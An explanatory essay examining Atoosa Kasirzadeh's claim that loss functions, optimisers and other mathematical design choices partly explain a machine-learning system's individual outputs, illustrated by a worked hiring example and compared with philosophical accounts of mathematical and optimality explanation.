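# Do loss functions and other design choices explain a machine-learning output?

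## What a learning algorithm is made of, and what it is to explain its output

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns its rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples, rather than getting it from a programmer. Companies and public bodies use such systems to sort job applications, score borrowers and estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The learned rule is often too complicated for anyone to understand, so a person the system turns down may get no explanation. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply one, mostly by pointing to properties of the case, such as the applicant's age. In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that the mathematics of a system's design also explains part of its output. Her claim draws on a broader philosophical debate over whether mathematical facts can explain events or only causes can.

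To judge the claim, we need to know something about how a learning system is made and what philosophers mean by an explanation. An example from Kasirzadeh's *Mathematical decisions and non-causal elements of explainable AI* (2019) illustrates both. Nora, a competent candidate, applies to a company that screens applications with a learning algorithm. The company defines a good employee as one who stays a long time, because staff turnover costs it money. The program predicts that Nora would leave too soon and rejects her. Nora wants to know the true reason, even if it isn't a satisfying one.

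### From past employees to a rule

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), following a textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, describes a learning algorithm as a combination of a dataset, a model, a loss function and an optimisation procedure.

The dataset here is the company's record of past employees. For each person, it contains some measured properties, called features, and a right answer for the program to learn from, called the label. Nora's features might include her age, her education level and how long she held her earlier jobs. The label for a past employee is the number of years that person stayed, so length of stay is the training target, the quantity the company trains the system to predict.

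The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives a different rule for turning features into a prediction. In a neural network, the kind of model Kasirzadeh has in mind, the parameters are mostly weights on the connections between layers of simple computing units.

The loss function scores how bad a prediction is. Training is the search for parameters that make the average score over the whole record small:

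$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of past employees, $x_i$ represents the features of employee $i$, and $y_i$ is the number of years that employee stayed. All the parameters together are written $\theta$, and $f_\theta$ is the rule the model follows when the parameters have those values, so $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the prediction for employee $i$. The loss function $\ell$ takes the prediction and the true answer and returns a number, which is small when the two agree. Adding up these numbers and dividing by $n$ gives the average loss, usually called the empirical risk (*Model-Based Deep Learning*, 2022). The expression "arg min" means "the values of $\theta$ that make what follows smallest", and $\hat\theta$ denotes those values. Kasirzadeh's example of a loss is squared error, the square of the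 difference between the prediction and the true answer. Engineers can choose other losses, and the choice affects which prediction counts as best.

Some small numbers make the search easier to follow. Suppose that the company has records of only two past employees and uses only one feature, the average length of a person's earlier jobs. The first employee averaged 1 year in earlier jobs and stayed for 2. The second averaged 3 years and stayed for 4. Let the model be $f(x) = wx$, with a single parameter $w$, and let the loss be squared error. The average loss is then

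$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2-w)^2 + (4-3w)^2\big].$$

With $w$ at 0, the program predicts that everybody leaves on the first day, and the average loss is 10.

The optimiser then adjusts $w$ to reduce the loss. Most optimisers for deep learning build on gradient descent, which computes the slope of the average loss at the current parameter values and moves the parameters a short way downhill. Here the slope is $10w - 14$. At $w = 0$ it equals −14, so raising $w$ lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the first step takes $w$ to 0.7 and the loss falls to 2.65. The second takes $w$ to 1.05 and the loss to about 0.81. Each further step halves the remaining distance to 1.4, where the slope is zero and the loss is 0.2, the lowest value this model can reach on these data.

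A neural network has far too many parameters for anyone to do this by hand. Instead, backpropagation computes the slopes by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer. The network's loss also lacks the simple bowl shape of the example, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to end at the lowest point, as Räz (2024) points out in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*.

In the small example, training produces the function $f(x) = 1.4x$. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a supervised learning algorithm as a function that takes a dataset as input and returns another function, the learned model. Nora's application goes to the learned model. Suppose her earlier jobs lasted 1.5 years on average. The model predicts 2.1 years, which is below the company's cut-off of 3, so the program rejects her. Kasirzadeh introduces another candidate, Aron, who has a very similar CV but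 stayed longer in his jobs. Suppose his jobs lasted 2.5 years on average. The model predicts 3.5 years, and he gets the job.

The model's number is 1.4 because of the training data, the loss function and the optimiser. Training is over by the time the program scores Nora, though, and the program calculates her result from only that number, her 1.5 and the cut-off. The design of the system can therefore seem to belong to the model's history and not to an account of her rejection, even though a different design could have produced a different number.

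The loss function also didn't measure anything about Nora. It scored predictions for past employees, and only on average. Even when the loss is at its lowest, the rule predicts 1.4 years for the first employee, who stayed 2. Engineers check separately whether the rule does well on people outside the record, by holding back part of the data as a test set. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes machine learning from optimisation by this concern with error on new inputs.

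Nora's case is supervised learning, in which the system learns from examples that come with right answers. In self-supervised learning, the system gets its labels from the data themselves through a made-up task (*Multi-objective Deep Learning*, 2024), such as predicting the next word of a text. In reward-based learning, usually called reinforcement learning, the system takes a sequence of actions and learns which ones bring in the most reward over time (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). These learning styles differ in the kind of signal the system learns from. In 2021, *Dive into Deep Learning* credited supervised learning with most of the successful uses of machine learning in industry, but three years later Räz suggested that self-supervised language models may have overtaken it.

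### What Nora is asking for

Philosophers commonly treat an explanation as an answer to a why-question. They call the thing explained the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. In Räz's example, someone asks why a window shattered. The shattering is the explanandum, and the explanans is that somebody threw a rock at the window. In Nora's case, the explanandum is her rejection. The disagreement is over what the explanans may include.

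A statement can be true without being an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, whose entry on a species may be entirely accurate yet explain nothing that a biologist wants explained. Similarly, the company could give Nora everything, including the training data, the record of the training run and all the parameters. Räz denies that this would be an explanation, because nobody could take it in, but he makes an exception for functions simple enough to understand in full. In the small example, "We multiply your average job length by 1.4 and require at least 3" would describe the rule completely, and Nora could follow it.

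Most why-questions also have an unspoken contrast, the alternative that the questioner has in mind. In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, a chapter of his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen considers why Adam ate the apple. Hunger is a good answer to why he ate it rather than give it back to Eve. It doesn't explain why he chose the apple over other fruit in the garden, since another fruit would have filled him just as well. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, surveyed more than 250 papers on how people explain things to one another and concluded in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that explanations always have a contrast, spoken or not.

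Nora's question can imply at least two contrasts, which Miller (2018) distinguishes in *Contrastive Explanation*. She may want to know why the program rejected her rather than accepting her, which never happened. Or she may want to know why it rejected her but accepted Aron, both of which happened. For either question, Miller relies on the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that an explanation must cite a cause of the outcome being explained, and that this cause must have no counterpart in the history of the contrast case. For example, a bird's beak doesn't explain why an image classifier labelled it a crow rather than a magpie, because magpies have beaks too.

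Under Lipton's condition, the loss function used in training cannot explain why Nora and Aron got different results, because the same trained function scored both. The difference between them is 1.5 years against 2.5. Miller's scheme also covers contrasts over time. Suppose Nora had applied a year earlier with the same features and the program had accepted her, and the company had since retrained it with the same cut-off. Her features cannot explain why her result changed, because they stayed the same, so we would look at what the company did differently in training.

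So it matters a good deal who chooses the contrast, and Räz is wary of fixing it too early. If the company tells Nora which changes to her CV would have got her the job, it takes its own model for granted, when her complaint may be that it should have used a different one. Räz also doubts that every request for an explanation involves a contrast. "Why did I get this prediction?" can be an open question about the prediction's entire history.

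Interests also affect which cause people cite. In an example van Fraassen takes from N. R. Hanson, a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake block, and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the bend. All four may be right, but *The Pragmatics of Explanation* denies that one can simply add their answers together, because the planner holds the brakes fixed and imagines the shrubbery gone, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubbery fixed and imagines better brakes. Kasirzadeh is less concerned about this and regards the different explanations of an algorithm's output as complementary.

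The explanandum can also vary in breadth. We can ask about a particular output, meaning what one trained model returns for one input, such as why the program returned 2.1 for Nora. We can also ask about a pattern over many outputs, such as why the program predicts short stays for people whose earlier jobs were short. Räz discusses the still broader question of why large neural networks in general do well on examples outside their training data. An explanation of a pattern may not explain its instances. For example, the company may know why its program rejects a third of all applicants without knowing why it rejected Nora.

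Van Fraassen would complicate this distinction, because he holds that anyone who explains a single event explains it as an event of some kind. For example, physics can explain a uranium atom's decay as a decay, but not as a decay at this moment rather than another. If he is right, even an answer meant only for Nora treats her rejection as a rejection of some type, and people may disagree about which type matters.

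One way to explain Nora's rejection is to cite her features, such as an average stay of only a year and a half in her earlier jobs. Another is to cite causes, as in Kasirzadeh's example that Nora's ethnicity led the model to give her a lower score. The two overlap, since ethnicity can be a feature. But a feature explanation may report only an association between a property and the output, whereas anyone who offers a causal explanation also claims that the property helped to produce the output. A third way is to cite the system's design: the company trained its program to predict length of stay and minimise squared error, and a program designed differently might have accepted her. In a 2019 paper, Kasirzadeh divides Nora's question into five: which features caused her rejection, which merely correlated with it, what statistical assumptions and optimisation lay behind it, what part the training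 data played, and why those measurable features were chosen to represent her.

Nobody disputes that Nora's score would not exist without the company's design choices. The open question is whether citing those choices explains why a trained model returned this output for this input, or explains only patterns across many outputs and many models. If design choices do explain an output, a further question is whether they do so as ordinary causes, a few steps earlier in the causal chain than her CV, or whether the mathematics itself is part of the explanation.

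## The argument that design explains outputs

Most work on explaining algorithms has looked for causes. Miller's survey excluded non-causal explanations, and Kasirzadeh set out to fill the gap. She first made her argument in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (2019). *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* repeats it with new examples and some changes of wording that affect how much it proves.

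### The argument in steps

The 2021 version takes only a few lines. Laid out as premises, it goes like this:

1. Mathematical and optimality facts define how a machine-learning algorithm reasons. (An optimality fact is a fact about what is best by some measure, for example that 1.4 gives the lowest average loss on the company's record.)
2. Whatever defines the algorithm's reasoning governs how it processes data.
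3. So mathematical and optimality facts help to determine the output.
4. Whatever helps to determine an output partly explains it.
5. So mathematical and optimality facts partly explain why the algorithm produced that output.

Kasirzadeh doesn't state the fourth premise as a premise, but she relies on it when she infers "must (partially) explain" from "govern and determine". By including "partially", she claims only that a full explanation of Nora's rejection must include the loss function, not that the loss function is the whole reason for it.

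The first premise runs together a choice and a mathematical fact. The company chose squared error and could have chosen something else. But given squared error and the two past employees, the best value of the parameter is 1.4, and nobody could have made it otherwise. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, makes the general point that 2 + 2 could not be 5 no matter what we do. So when Kasirzadeh asks what would have happened under different mathematics, she is asking about a different choice of mathematics. If Nora would then have got the job, the choice mattered, but that doesn't yet show that a mathematical fact explained anything by itself. To show that, Kasirzadeh relies on other philosophers' examples, such as the mother who can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children.

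### Six kinds of explanation

Mathematical and optimality explanations form one of the six kinds of explanation in the 2021 paper. Three of the kinds are based on the system's design, and the other three on features of the case.

| Kind | What it cites | In Nora's case |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and optimality (design) | The loss function, learning style, optimiser and the theorems behind them | The company trained the program to make squared error small |
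| Representational (design) | Which properties the designers measure, and how | The program receives Nora only as a few numbers |
| Training data (design) | The size and make-up of the record | The record might cover only people under 24 |
| Correlational (feature) | A property that goes together with the output | Short earlier jobs go with short predicted stays |
| Causal (feature) | A property that changes the output | Nora's ethnicity lowered her score |
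| Example-based (feature) | A comparable case | Aron had a similar CV but stayed longer in his jobs |

The 2019 paper lists five kinds, from the most global (how the network represents an applicant at all) to the most local (a comparison with one other applicant). Training data became a separate kind in 2021.

Kasirzadeh calls her view "maximalist". A minimalist explanation gives a particular audience something it can understand, while a maximalist one adds the technical and mathematical process behind the decision, even if a layperson can't follow it. She wants maximalist explanations where a decision can do serious harm, as in hiring or parole, but accepts a less complete explanation for a program that sorts dog photographs by breed for fun.

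Kasirzadeh's main reason is that feature explanations leave out things the public needs to know. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output, might show Nora what the program responded to in her application, but not why anyone should trust the program. An explanation can also be easy to understand and still omit the most important factor in a decision. For example, a bank may tell a rejected customer that he would have got the credit card with John's age and salary, but not mention why it mainly rejected him. Kasirzadeh adds that it is easier to shorten a full explanation than to expand a thin one.

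These are good reasons for a company to disclose its design, but weaker reasons to think that the design explains Nora's rejection, since a regulator may need to know the loss function whether or not it made any difference to her. Kasirzadeh sometimes conflates the two questions. For instance, she supposes that the program rejected Nora because Nora is female, and says that this would be true but not a good explanation. The decision would be bad, but the explanation would still tell Nora exactly why the program rejected her.

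She also writes that "explanations are reasons". Another paper, *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, denies that the usual explanation tools can show a model's reasons for what it does. It argues against other philosophers, but one of its points applies here. On one family of views, explaining a decision by the decision-maker's reasons means showing it in a positive light from the decision-maker's own standpoint. "The program minimised squared error" gives Nora some information about where her number came from, but it doesn't present her rejection as sensible.

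A rival kind of pluralism gives a rule for when each explanation is useful. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) sorts explanations by the interventions they target, meaning what somebody might change, and judges each explanation by how well those interventions work. By that standard, Nora needs an explanation that cites her features if she plans to apply again, while an engineer about to retrain the program needs one that cites the loss. Like Kasirzadeh, the paper holds that no kind of explanation absorbs the others, but it requires each kind to be useful for something, a test that a maximalist list lacks.

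### Four examples

Kasirzadeh uses insurance to illustrate how mathematics can explain. An insurer can't know which customers will claim, but by the law of large numbers, the average claim over many independent customers tends to be close to the expected one. Suppose each customer pays a yearly premium of $130 and has a 1% chance of claiming $10,000 that year. With 100 customers, two claims are enough to exceed the total premiums, which happens in about 26% of years. With 10,000 customers, the insurer expects 100 claims, and it would take 131 to exceed the premiums, which happens in well under 1% of years.

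The theorem explains why large insurance pools rarely fail. It doesn't explain why one customer made a claim, or why the insurer put him in an expensive risk group. The example supports the idea that mathematics can explain patterns, but her thesis is about particular outputs.

Her tumour classifier example is meant to extend the point to machine learning. The program labels a tumour malignant because the tumour is probably like the malignant ones in a sample, and mathematical facts "warrant" that judgement. But warranting a method means giving grounds for trusting it. The law of large numbers gives the same grounds whichever label the program produces, so it can't explain why the label was malignant rather than benign. The tumour's properties and the trained function together explain that.

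The nurse schedule works much better. A hospital draws up its rota by linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan that satisfies a list of constraints. Suppose one nurse must work on Tuesday night, Ana costs $200 for the shift, Ben costs $240, and nothing else separates them. The program picks Ana because every rota with Ben on that shift costs more. That is a real optimality explanation of a particular output. (If Ana and Ben had cost the same, the optimum wouldn't have settled who worked, and we would have to look at how the solver breaks ties.)

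An important difference is that the hospital's program solves its optimisation problem while producing the rota, whereas Nora's program had solved its own before she applied.

The last example, which appears only in the 2021 paper, is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed all 189 people on board. On Kasirzadeh's account, an algorithm that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor. When the sensor malfunctioned and sent a wrong reading, the algorithm kept pushing the nose down. She says that a more robust design would have produced a different outcome. That seems right, and poor design is surely part of why the plane crashed. But reliance on one sensor is an engineering decision with ordinary causal effects, and the explanation involves no theorem, optimum or training. The case therefore shows that design can explain an output, but leaves open whether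 mathematics can.

### "Would" and "could"

Kasirzadeh writes that with different mathematical assumptions "a different decision outcome would have been produced". Later she writes that a different loss function, for instance, "could" result in a different output. The 2019 paper says that representing the applicant differently, or deciding in some non-statistical way, "might" change the outcome. These are very different claims, as the small hiring example shows.

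With the company's same two past employees and 3-year cut-off, changing only the loss changes the best multiplier for average job length. The best multiplier is different under absolute error, which scores a prediction by its distance from the truth, and different again under a lopsided version that counts each year of underestimate four times as heavily as a year of overestimate.

| Loss | Best multiplier | Nora (1.5 years) | Another applicant (2.2 years) |
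|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.40 | 2.10, rejected | 3.08, accepted |
| Absolute error | 1.33 | 2.00, rejected | 2.93, rejected |
| Lopsided error | 2.00 | 3.00, accepted | 4.40, accepted |

The choice between squared and absolute error determines whether the second applicant gets the job. It makes this difference only for applicants whose earlier jobs lasted between about 2.14 and 2.25 years, and Nora isn't one of them. The choice explains why the program returned 2.1 for her rather than 2.0, but not why it rejected her, because it would have rejected her either way.

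A different loss could still have let Nora in, since the lopsided one would have, but that is a very weak claim about her case. Some loss or other could have let in almost anybody, and the claim would hold even if nearly every loss a company might reasonably use gave the same answer. An explanation has to specify the replacement loss and the output it would have produced.

*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) sets out the philosopher James Woodward's version of this test, in which one thing helps explain another if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on the first changes the second. One such intervention is enough, so the test is easy to pass, and the loss function passes it in Nora's case because of the lopsided alternative. But we know that it passes only because we picked a particular loss and calculated the result.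 The paper also applies the test only to how outputs vary across cases, not to single outputs.

Kasirzadeh cites a comparison of two kinds of image-recognition network, convolutional and capsule networks, and reports that "in some cases" a change of mathematical design made a significant difference to the output. This supports a claim about some cases, but she concludes that mathematical and optimality facts must partly explain a given output, which is a claim about every case.

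### What determines an output and what explains it

The fourth premise also implies that far too many things are explanations. The power supply helped determine Nora's result, since the computer would have returned nothing without electricity. So did the fact that 1.4 times 1.5 is 2.1. Neither answers Nora's question, which is why the program rejected her rather than accepting her.

Adding more of what determined the output doesn't help explain it, as Räz said of giving Nora every parameter. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise says that writing out an entire language model as one mathematical function would not on its own explain the model's behaviour in a specific context. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that we can understand each part of a neural network without understanding the whole system.

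A maximalist could reply that these objections are about human understanding, and that an explanation may be correct even if nobody can understand it. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection about the power supply, which doesn't depend on how hard anything is to understand.

The argument needs a narrower fourth premise. One candidate is that if a fact helps to determine an output, and a specified change to that fact would have produced a named alternative instead, then the fact partly explains why the output occurred *rather than that alternative*. Premises 1 to 3 would then no longer be enough to show that design must explain an output. Someone would have to check whether the design fact meets this condition for each output, and the general conclusion would be only that design sometimes explains outputs. Some philosophers would resist this repair because they think an explanation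 can work by showing that an outcome had to happen, whether or not anything could have changed it. To use that reply, Kasirzadeh would need to show that Nora's rejection had to happen in that sense, and her discussion of other possible designs suggests that it did not.

She also argues that designers must choose the data, the measurements and the learning method before anyone can look for links between features and outputs, so feature explanations "can make sense" only once a design is in place. This is true, but a precondition of an explanation need not be part of it. When van Fraassen's town planner blames the shrubbery for the road death, he takes the car's brakes for granted, but that doesn't make the brakes part of his explanation.

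### The proof behind backpropagation

Kasirzadeh uses backpropagation, the method that computes the slopes of a network's loss, to support the role of optimality facts. In both the 2019 and 2021 versions of the paper, Kasirzadeh writes that backpropagation rests on four equations, which we should trust because we can prove them. In the 2019 version, the proof is that all four follow from the chain rule. In the 2021 version, Kasirzadeh leaves out the chain rule and makes the much stronger claim that the proof shows the equations enable the algorithm to learn "with a high degree of accuracy".

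The chain rule shows only that the slopes are correct, and a learner can have correct slopes and still learn nothing. In the hiring example, steps of size 0.05 took $w$ smoothly towards 1.4. With steps of size 0.3, again starting from 0, the first step takes $w$ to 4.2, the second to −4.2 and the third to 12.6. The loss rises from 10 to 39.4 and then to 157, and keeps rising, even though every slope is exact.

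A low loss would not show that the program can predict how long Nora would stay, either. If somebody had filled in the past employees' lengths of stay at random, backpropagation would still compute the slopes correctly, but the program would be useless for that prediction. Mathematicians have limited results about whether gradient methods converge and how well learners do on new data. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), convergence results in simple settings motivate the use of the same methods on more complex networks, and the bounds on learning are loose, though they help explain why networks often generalise better with more data.

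Even if the stronger claim were true, it wouldn't explain Nora's rejection, because the same proof covers both a network that would reject her and one that would accept her. Backpropagation doesn't even make a difference here, because the company would have ended up with the same program if it had computed the same slopes by a slower method and changed nothing else.

### One person and the group

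In both papers, Kasirzadeh raises one doubt about her own argument. She concedes that statistical explanations may have limits when we ask why a person got a particular decision, because the law of large numbers holds for large bodies of data and not for a single individual. She calls it a "hard question" how a highly probable result justifies a decision about an individual.

The doubt has two parts, one about explaining the decision and one about justifying it. As far as explanation goes, Nora's output is certain, because the trained rule turns 1.5 into 2.1 every time. It is uncertain whether Nora herself would have left early. The rule was wrong about a past employee in the company's own record, and it may be wrong about her too. The doubt therefore applies mainly to justification, as does Kasirzadeh's most vivid example. In 2019 a judge in Rhode Island dismissed a speeding charge against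 a 96-year-old man who had been driving his handicapped son, who had cancer, to the doctor. The judge called him "a good man", and Kasirzadeh doubts that a neural network could learn to decide on such grounds.

### Why this output, and why this rule?

Buijsman's position is close to Kasirzadeh's, though he doesn't cite her, and he separates two questions that her argument tends to combine. One is why a system returned this output for this input, which we answer by showing how the output depends on the input. The other is why training produced this function rather than another, which we answer by looking at the data, the optimisation method and the settings. Like Kasirzadeh, he says only that different choices "could" have led to a different system.

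His best example justifies a "would", or something close to it, because people changed the design and saw the result change. Some facial recognition systems worked well on people with light skin and far less well on people with darker skin. Researchers traced the gap to training data that consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, and making the data more representative significantly reduced the gap. This explains a difference in accuracy between groups of people, but explaining why the system misidentified one particular person would take further work.

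The reason a company ended up with one function rather than another can also lie outside the mathematics, as with the cost of staff turnover in Nora's case. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Beyond Model Interpretability* that machine-learning models are not self-standing mathematical entities and that their outputs sometimes need "socio-structural" explanations, which cite the social setting around the model. This fits the breadth of her earlier framework. It also means that even a complete account of the loss and the optimiser may leave out what somebody in Nora's position most wants to know.

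A mathematical fact about a design can sometimes explain more than any of her examples show. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, accepts non-causal explanations of networks but insists that even a stable correlation explains nothing unless a change in one thing would have changed the other. He uses a simple case from a 2014 piece by Olah. Points of class A lie in the middle of a line, between −1/3 and 1/3, and points of class B lie further out on both sides. A network with a single hidden unit of the usual smooth kind can cut the line in only one place. One cut can't separate the middle from both ends, so the network must fail, however long it is trained. A network with two hidden units can make the two cuts needed.

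Rabiza writes that a network with two units "would" classify these points correctly. The mathematics shows only that it could, since training still has to find suitable weights. The claim that a network with one unit fails is better supported, because the mathematics rules out success. But this explains only why the network gets some of the points wrong, not which ones, since that depends on where training leaves the cut.

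## When a mathematical or optimality fact explains something

In her 2019 paper, Kasirzadeh supports the idea that mathematics can explain events by citing philosophers including Marc Lange, Angela Potochnik, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice. Lange and Rice think that some explanations work without describing causes, but Potochnik treats explanations that appeal to an optimum as causal. The philosophers also set different conditions for a good explanation, so a fact about a program's design may meet some of these conditions and fail others.

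### Derivation from laws

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that we explain something by deriving it from laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), Hempel required an explanation to be a deductively valid argument from true premises, at least one of them a scientific law. An astronomer meets this requirement by deriving the 75-year period of Halley's comet from the law of gravitation and the size of its orbit. The derivation can include any amount of mathematics.

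A derivation can also contain premises that had nothing to do with the outcome. A standard example is table salt that somebody has put under a spell. All such salt dissolves in water, so we can derive that this spoonful will dissolve from the fact that it is under the spell and in water. The premises are true and the argument is valid, but the spell didn't help the salt dissolve.

The same thing can happen with Nora. Her rejection follows from the multiplier of 1.4, her average of 1.5 years and the cut-off of 3. It still follows if we add that the company used squared error, that it computed the slopes by backpropagation, or that its office has a blue carpet. So a valid derivation doesn't settle whether the loss function belongs in the explanation or is as idle as the carpet. (It is also doubtful whether "multiply by 1.4" is a law of anything.)

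### Strawberries, knots and pendulums

In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, Lange (2013) requires more of an explanation than validity. His simplest example is a mother who fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 3 does not divide 23. Neither more patience nor different laws of physics would have helped her. Similarly, nobody has ever undone a trefoil knot (the simplest knot in a closed loop) without cutting it, because it is impossible. Such explanations, which Lange later called explanations by constraint, show that the outcome had to happen, with a necessity stronger than that of ordinary causal laws.

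The mother's explanation does mention causes. With 24 strawberries she would have succeeded, so most theories of causation count the number of strawberries as a cause of her failure. But Lange argues that the number explains her failure by helping to make success mathematically impossible, not by being a cause of it. The explanation also relies on physical facts, such as that strawberries don't multiply when people hand them round, but Lange answers that the question already takes these facts as fixed.

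He requires each explaining fact either to be more necessary than ordinary causal laws or to belong to the arrangement that the question is about. His example of an explanation that fails this condition concerns why planets move in ellipses. In each orbit, the planet's distances from two fixed points always add up to the same total, and by a theorem of geometry any such curve is an ellipse. This argument is valid and contains a mathematical truth, but it doesn't explain why the orbits are ellipses, because the fact about the distances is no more necessary than an ordinary causal law and isn't part of what we mean by a planetary orbit.

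In Nora's case, the company's choice of squared error can meet Lange's condition only as part of the arrangement, and whether it counts as part of the arrangement depends on who is asking. An engineer may ask why a program fitted to these records by squared error has 1.4 as its best multiplier rather than 1.5. Her question already includes the loss, so it can be answered mathematically. Nora asks why the program rejected her. She hasn't taken the loss for granted and may never have heard of it, so an answer that cites it needs some other support.

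Explanations by constraint are especially useful when several cases share a feature. Lange considers a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. It has at least four positions in which it can stay at rest, and a physicist can find them by working out the forces. There is also a shorter way. The pendulum's position depends on two angles, so every position corresponds to a point on the surface of a ring doughnut, and the potential energy gives each point a height. On any smooth landscape of that shape,

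$$N_{\text{low}} - N_{\text{saddle}} + N_{\text{high}} = 0,$$

where the three numbers count the low points, the saddle points (like mountain passes) and the peaks. There must be at least one low point and one peak, so there must be at least two saddles, which makes four places where the landscape is flat. The pendulum can rest at each of them.

A second double pendulum might have uneven weights and some springs attached. Calculating the forces on each pendulum would explain why each has at least four resting positions, but the match between them would still look like a coincidence. The doughnut argument explains why both must have at least four. Olah's points on a line are a similar case. If two engineers train one-unit networks from different starting weights and both networks fail, each network's training history can account for its failure, but only the fact about one cut explains why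 both had to fail.

Craver and Povich (2017) object in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* that Lange's account fails to capture the direction in which each of his explanations runs.

### What the outcome depends on

Other philosophers emphasize that the mother would have managed with 24 strawberries. Woodward's test, which relies on interventions, is one version of this idea. Rice's *Moving Beyond Causes* (2013) quotes a passage in which Woodward suggests an extension. If we can use a theory to work out how the outcome would have differed, but can't understand the difference as the effect of an intervention, the explanation may be non-causal. Woodward later added that a good explanation should leave out factors whose changes make no difference to the outcome. This excludes the spell from the explanation of why the salt dissolved, and the carpet from the explanation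 of Nora's rejection.

Alexander Reutlinger developed a looser version without interventions. He applies it to the seven bridges of Königsberg, which nobody could cross in a single walk using each bridge exactly once. A walker who passes through a piece of land arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so every piece of land needs an even number of bridges, except where the walk starts and ends. All four pieces of land in Königsberg had an odd number, five for one and three for each of the others. If any one bridge had been missing, only two would have had an odd number, and the walk would have been possible. In Reutlinger's view, the mathematics explains the walkers' failure because it shows what made the difference. Lina Jansson and Juha Saatsi also think that abstract explanations work by showing what an outcome depends on.

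According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is too generous. Suppose we have 81 stamps. If we couldn't arrange them in a nine-by-nine square, we wouldn't have 81, but the fact that nine nines are 81 doesn't explain why we have that many. A statement about what would have been different can be correct and still explain nothing, partly because mathematical dependence runs both ways.

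Unlike Reutlinger, who changes the bridges and keeps the mathematics fixed, Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley change the mathematics. Some species of cicada emerge from the ground every 13 or 17 years, and biologists have suggested that these prime-numbered cycles make them coincide less often with predators that have cycles of their own. A 12-year cicada that once coincided with a four-year predator would do so every time it emerged, but a 13-year cicada would do so only once in 52 years. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley conclude that if 13 had not been prime, a 13-year cycle would not have evolved. It is hard to know how to reason about a world in which 13 has extra factors, and the encyclopedia cites Kasirzadeh herself for questions about how we could know anything about it.

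Switching to the lopsided loss changes Nora's result, so her case doesn't require us to imagine different arithmetic. On a counterfactual account, that change is enough to make the loss part of the explanation, and the mathematics lets us work out the result.

### Why honeycomb cells are hexagonal

An optimality explanation adds a claim about what is best. Honeybees build combs of hexagonal cells out of wax, which takes them a lot of energy to make. If each cell encloses one square centimetre and each wall is shared by two cells, equilateral triangles need about 2.28 centimetres of wall per cell, squares need 2.00 and regular hexagons need 1.86. Hexagons therefore take 7% less wax than squares. In 1999 the mathematician Thomas Hales proved that no other way of dividing a flat surface into equal areas uses less wall, even if the cells have different shapes.

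The theorem is not about bees, so it would be true even if they built square cells and wasted wax. Rice therefore insists that showing that something is the best available option is never enough to explain why it exists. We can draw four requirements for the explanation from his description of these models.

An optimality explanation needs a measure of success, which for the honeycomb is the amount of wax used. In biology the real measure is usually fitness, roughly success in leaving descendants, but researchers often replace it with something easier to measure, such as energy gained. The explanation also needs a set of options, here the different ways of dividing up the comb, and constraints, such as cells of equal area and walls of negligible thickness. Finally, it needs a reason to think that the optimum was reached or nearly reached. For bees that reason is natural selection. Bees that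 used less wax left more offspring for long enough to shape how all of them build.

Changing any of these can change the answer. If the cells didn't need to have equal areas, for instance, Hales's theorem would not apply. Lange notes that two philosophers who use the honeycomb as an example of mathematical explanation don't say why equal areas would benefit the bees. A bigger problem is that real cells are three-dimensional, and their shape is very close to the most economical one but not equal to it. Lange lists several possible reasons, and the theorem doesn't establish which is right. Perhaps no bee ever had the nervous system to build the best shape, or such a nervous system would have had too many other disadvantages, or chance changes in the population were responsible.

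Lange concludes that people have combined two questions. The first is why bees that divide a flat comb into equal cells could never use less wax than hexagons take. Hales's theorem explains this, and the explanation is not causal. The second is why bees build hexagons. Lange classes the whole explanation of this as causal, because it describes what happened to generations of bees, with a theorem as one step.

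### Does the model only stand in for a history of selection?

Lange's verdict on the honeycomb suggests the general objection that an optimality model may just summarize a causal history. The biologist Richard Lewontin thought such models were a shortcut to be replaced once biologists could model the genetics directly. Potochnik (2007), in *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality*, agrees that they describe causes but not that they are temporary. In her view, modelers use them to represent the effect of selection on a trait and deliberately leave out the rest of the causal process.

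She argues that leaving things out can improve an explanation, as long as what remains is enough to account for the event. Her first criterion is

$$\Pr(E \mid C_{\text{expl}}) \approx \Pr(E \mid C),$$

where $E$ is the event, $C_{\text{expl}}$ is the set of causes that the explanation cites, and $C$ is the set of all the causes that influenced the event. The cited causes must make the event about as probable as the full set does. Her second criterion is that adding any of the omitted causes, alone or in combination, must hardly change that probability. Suppose selection favours one trait, but the population never had the genetic variation to develop it and has another trait instead. Selection alone then can't explain the trait the population has. Among the explanations that pass and that address what the researcher wants to know, Potochnik prefers the most general.

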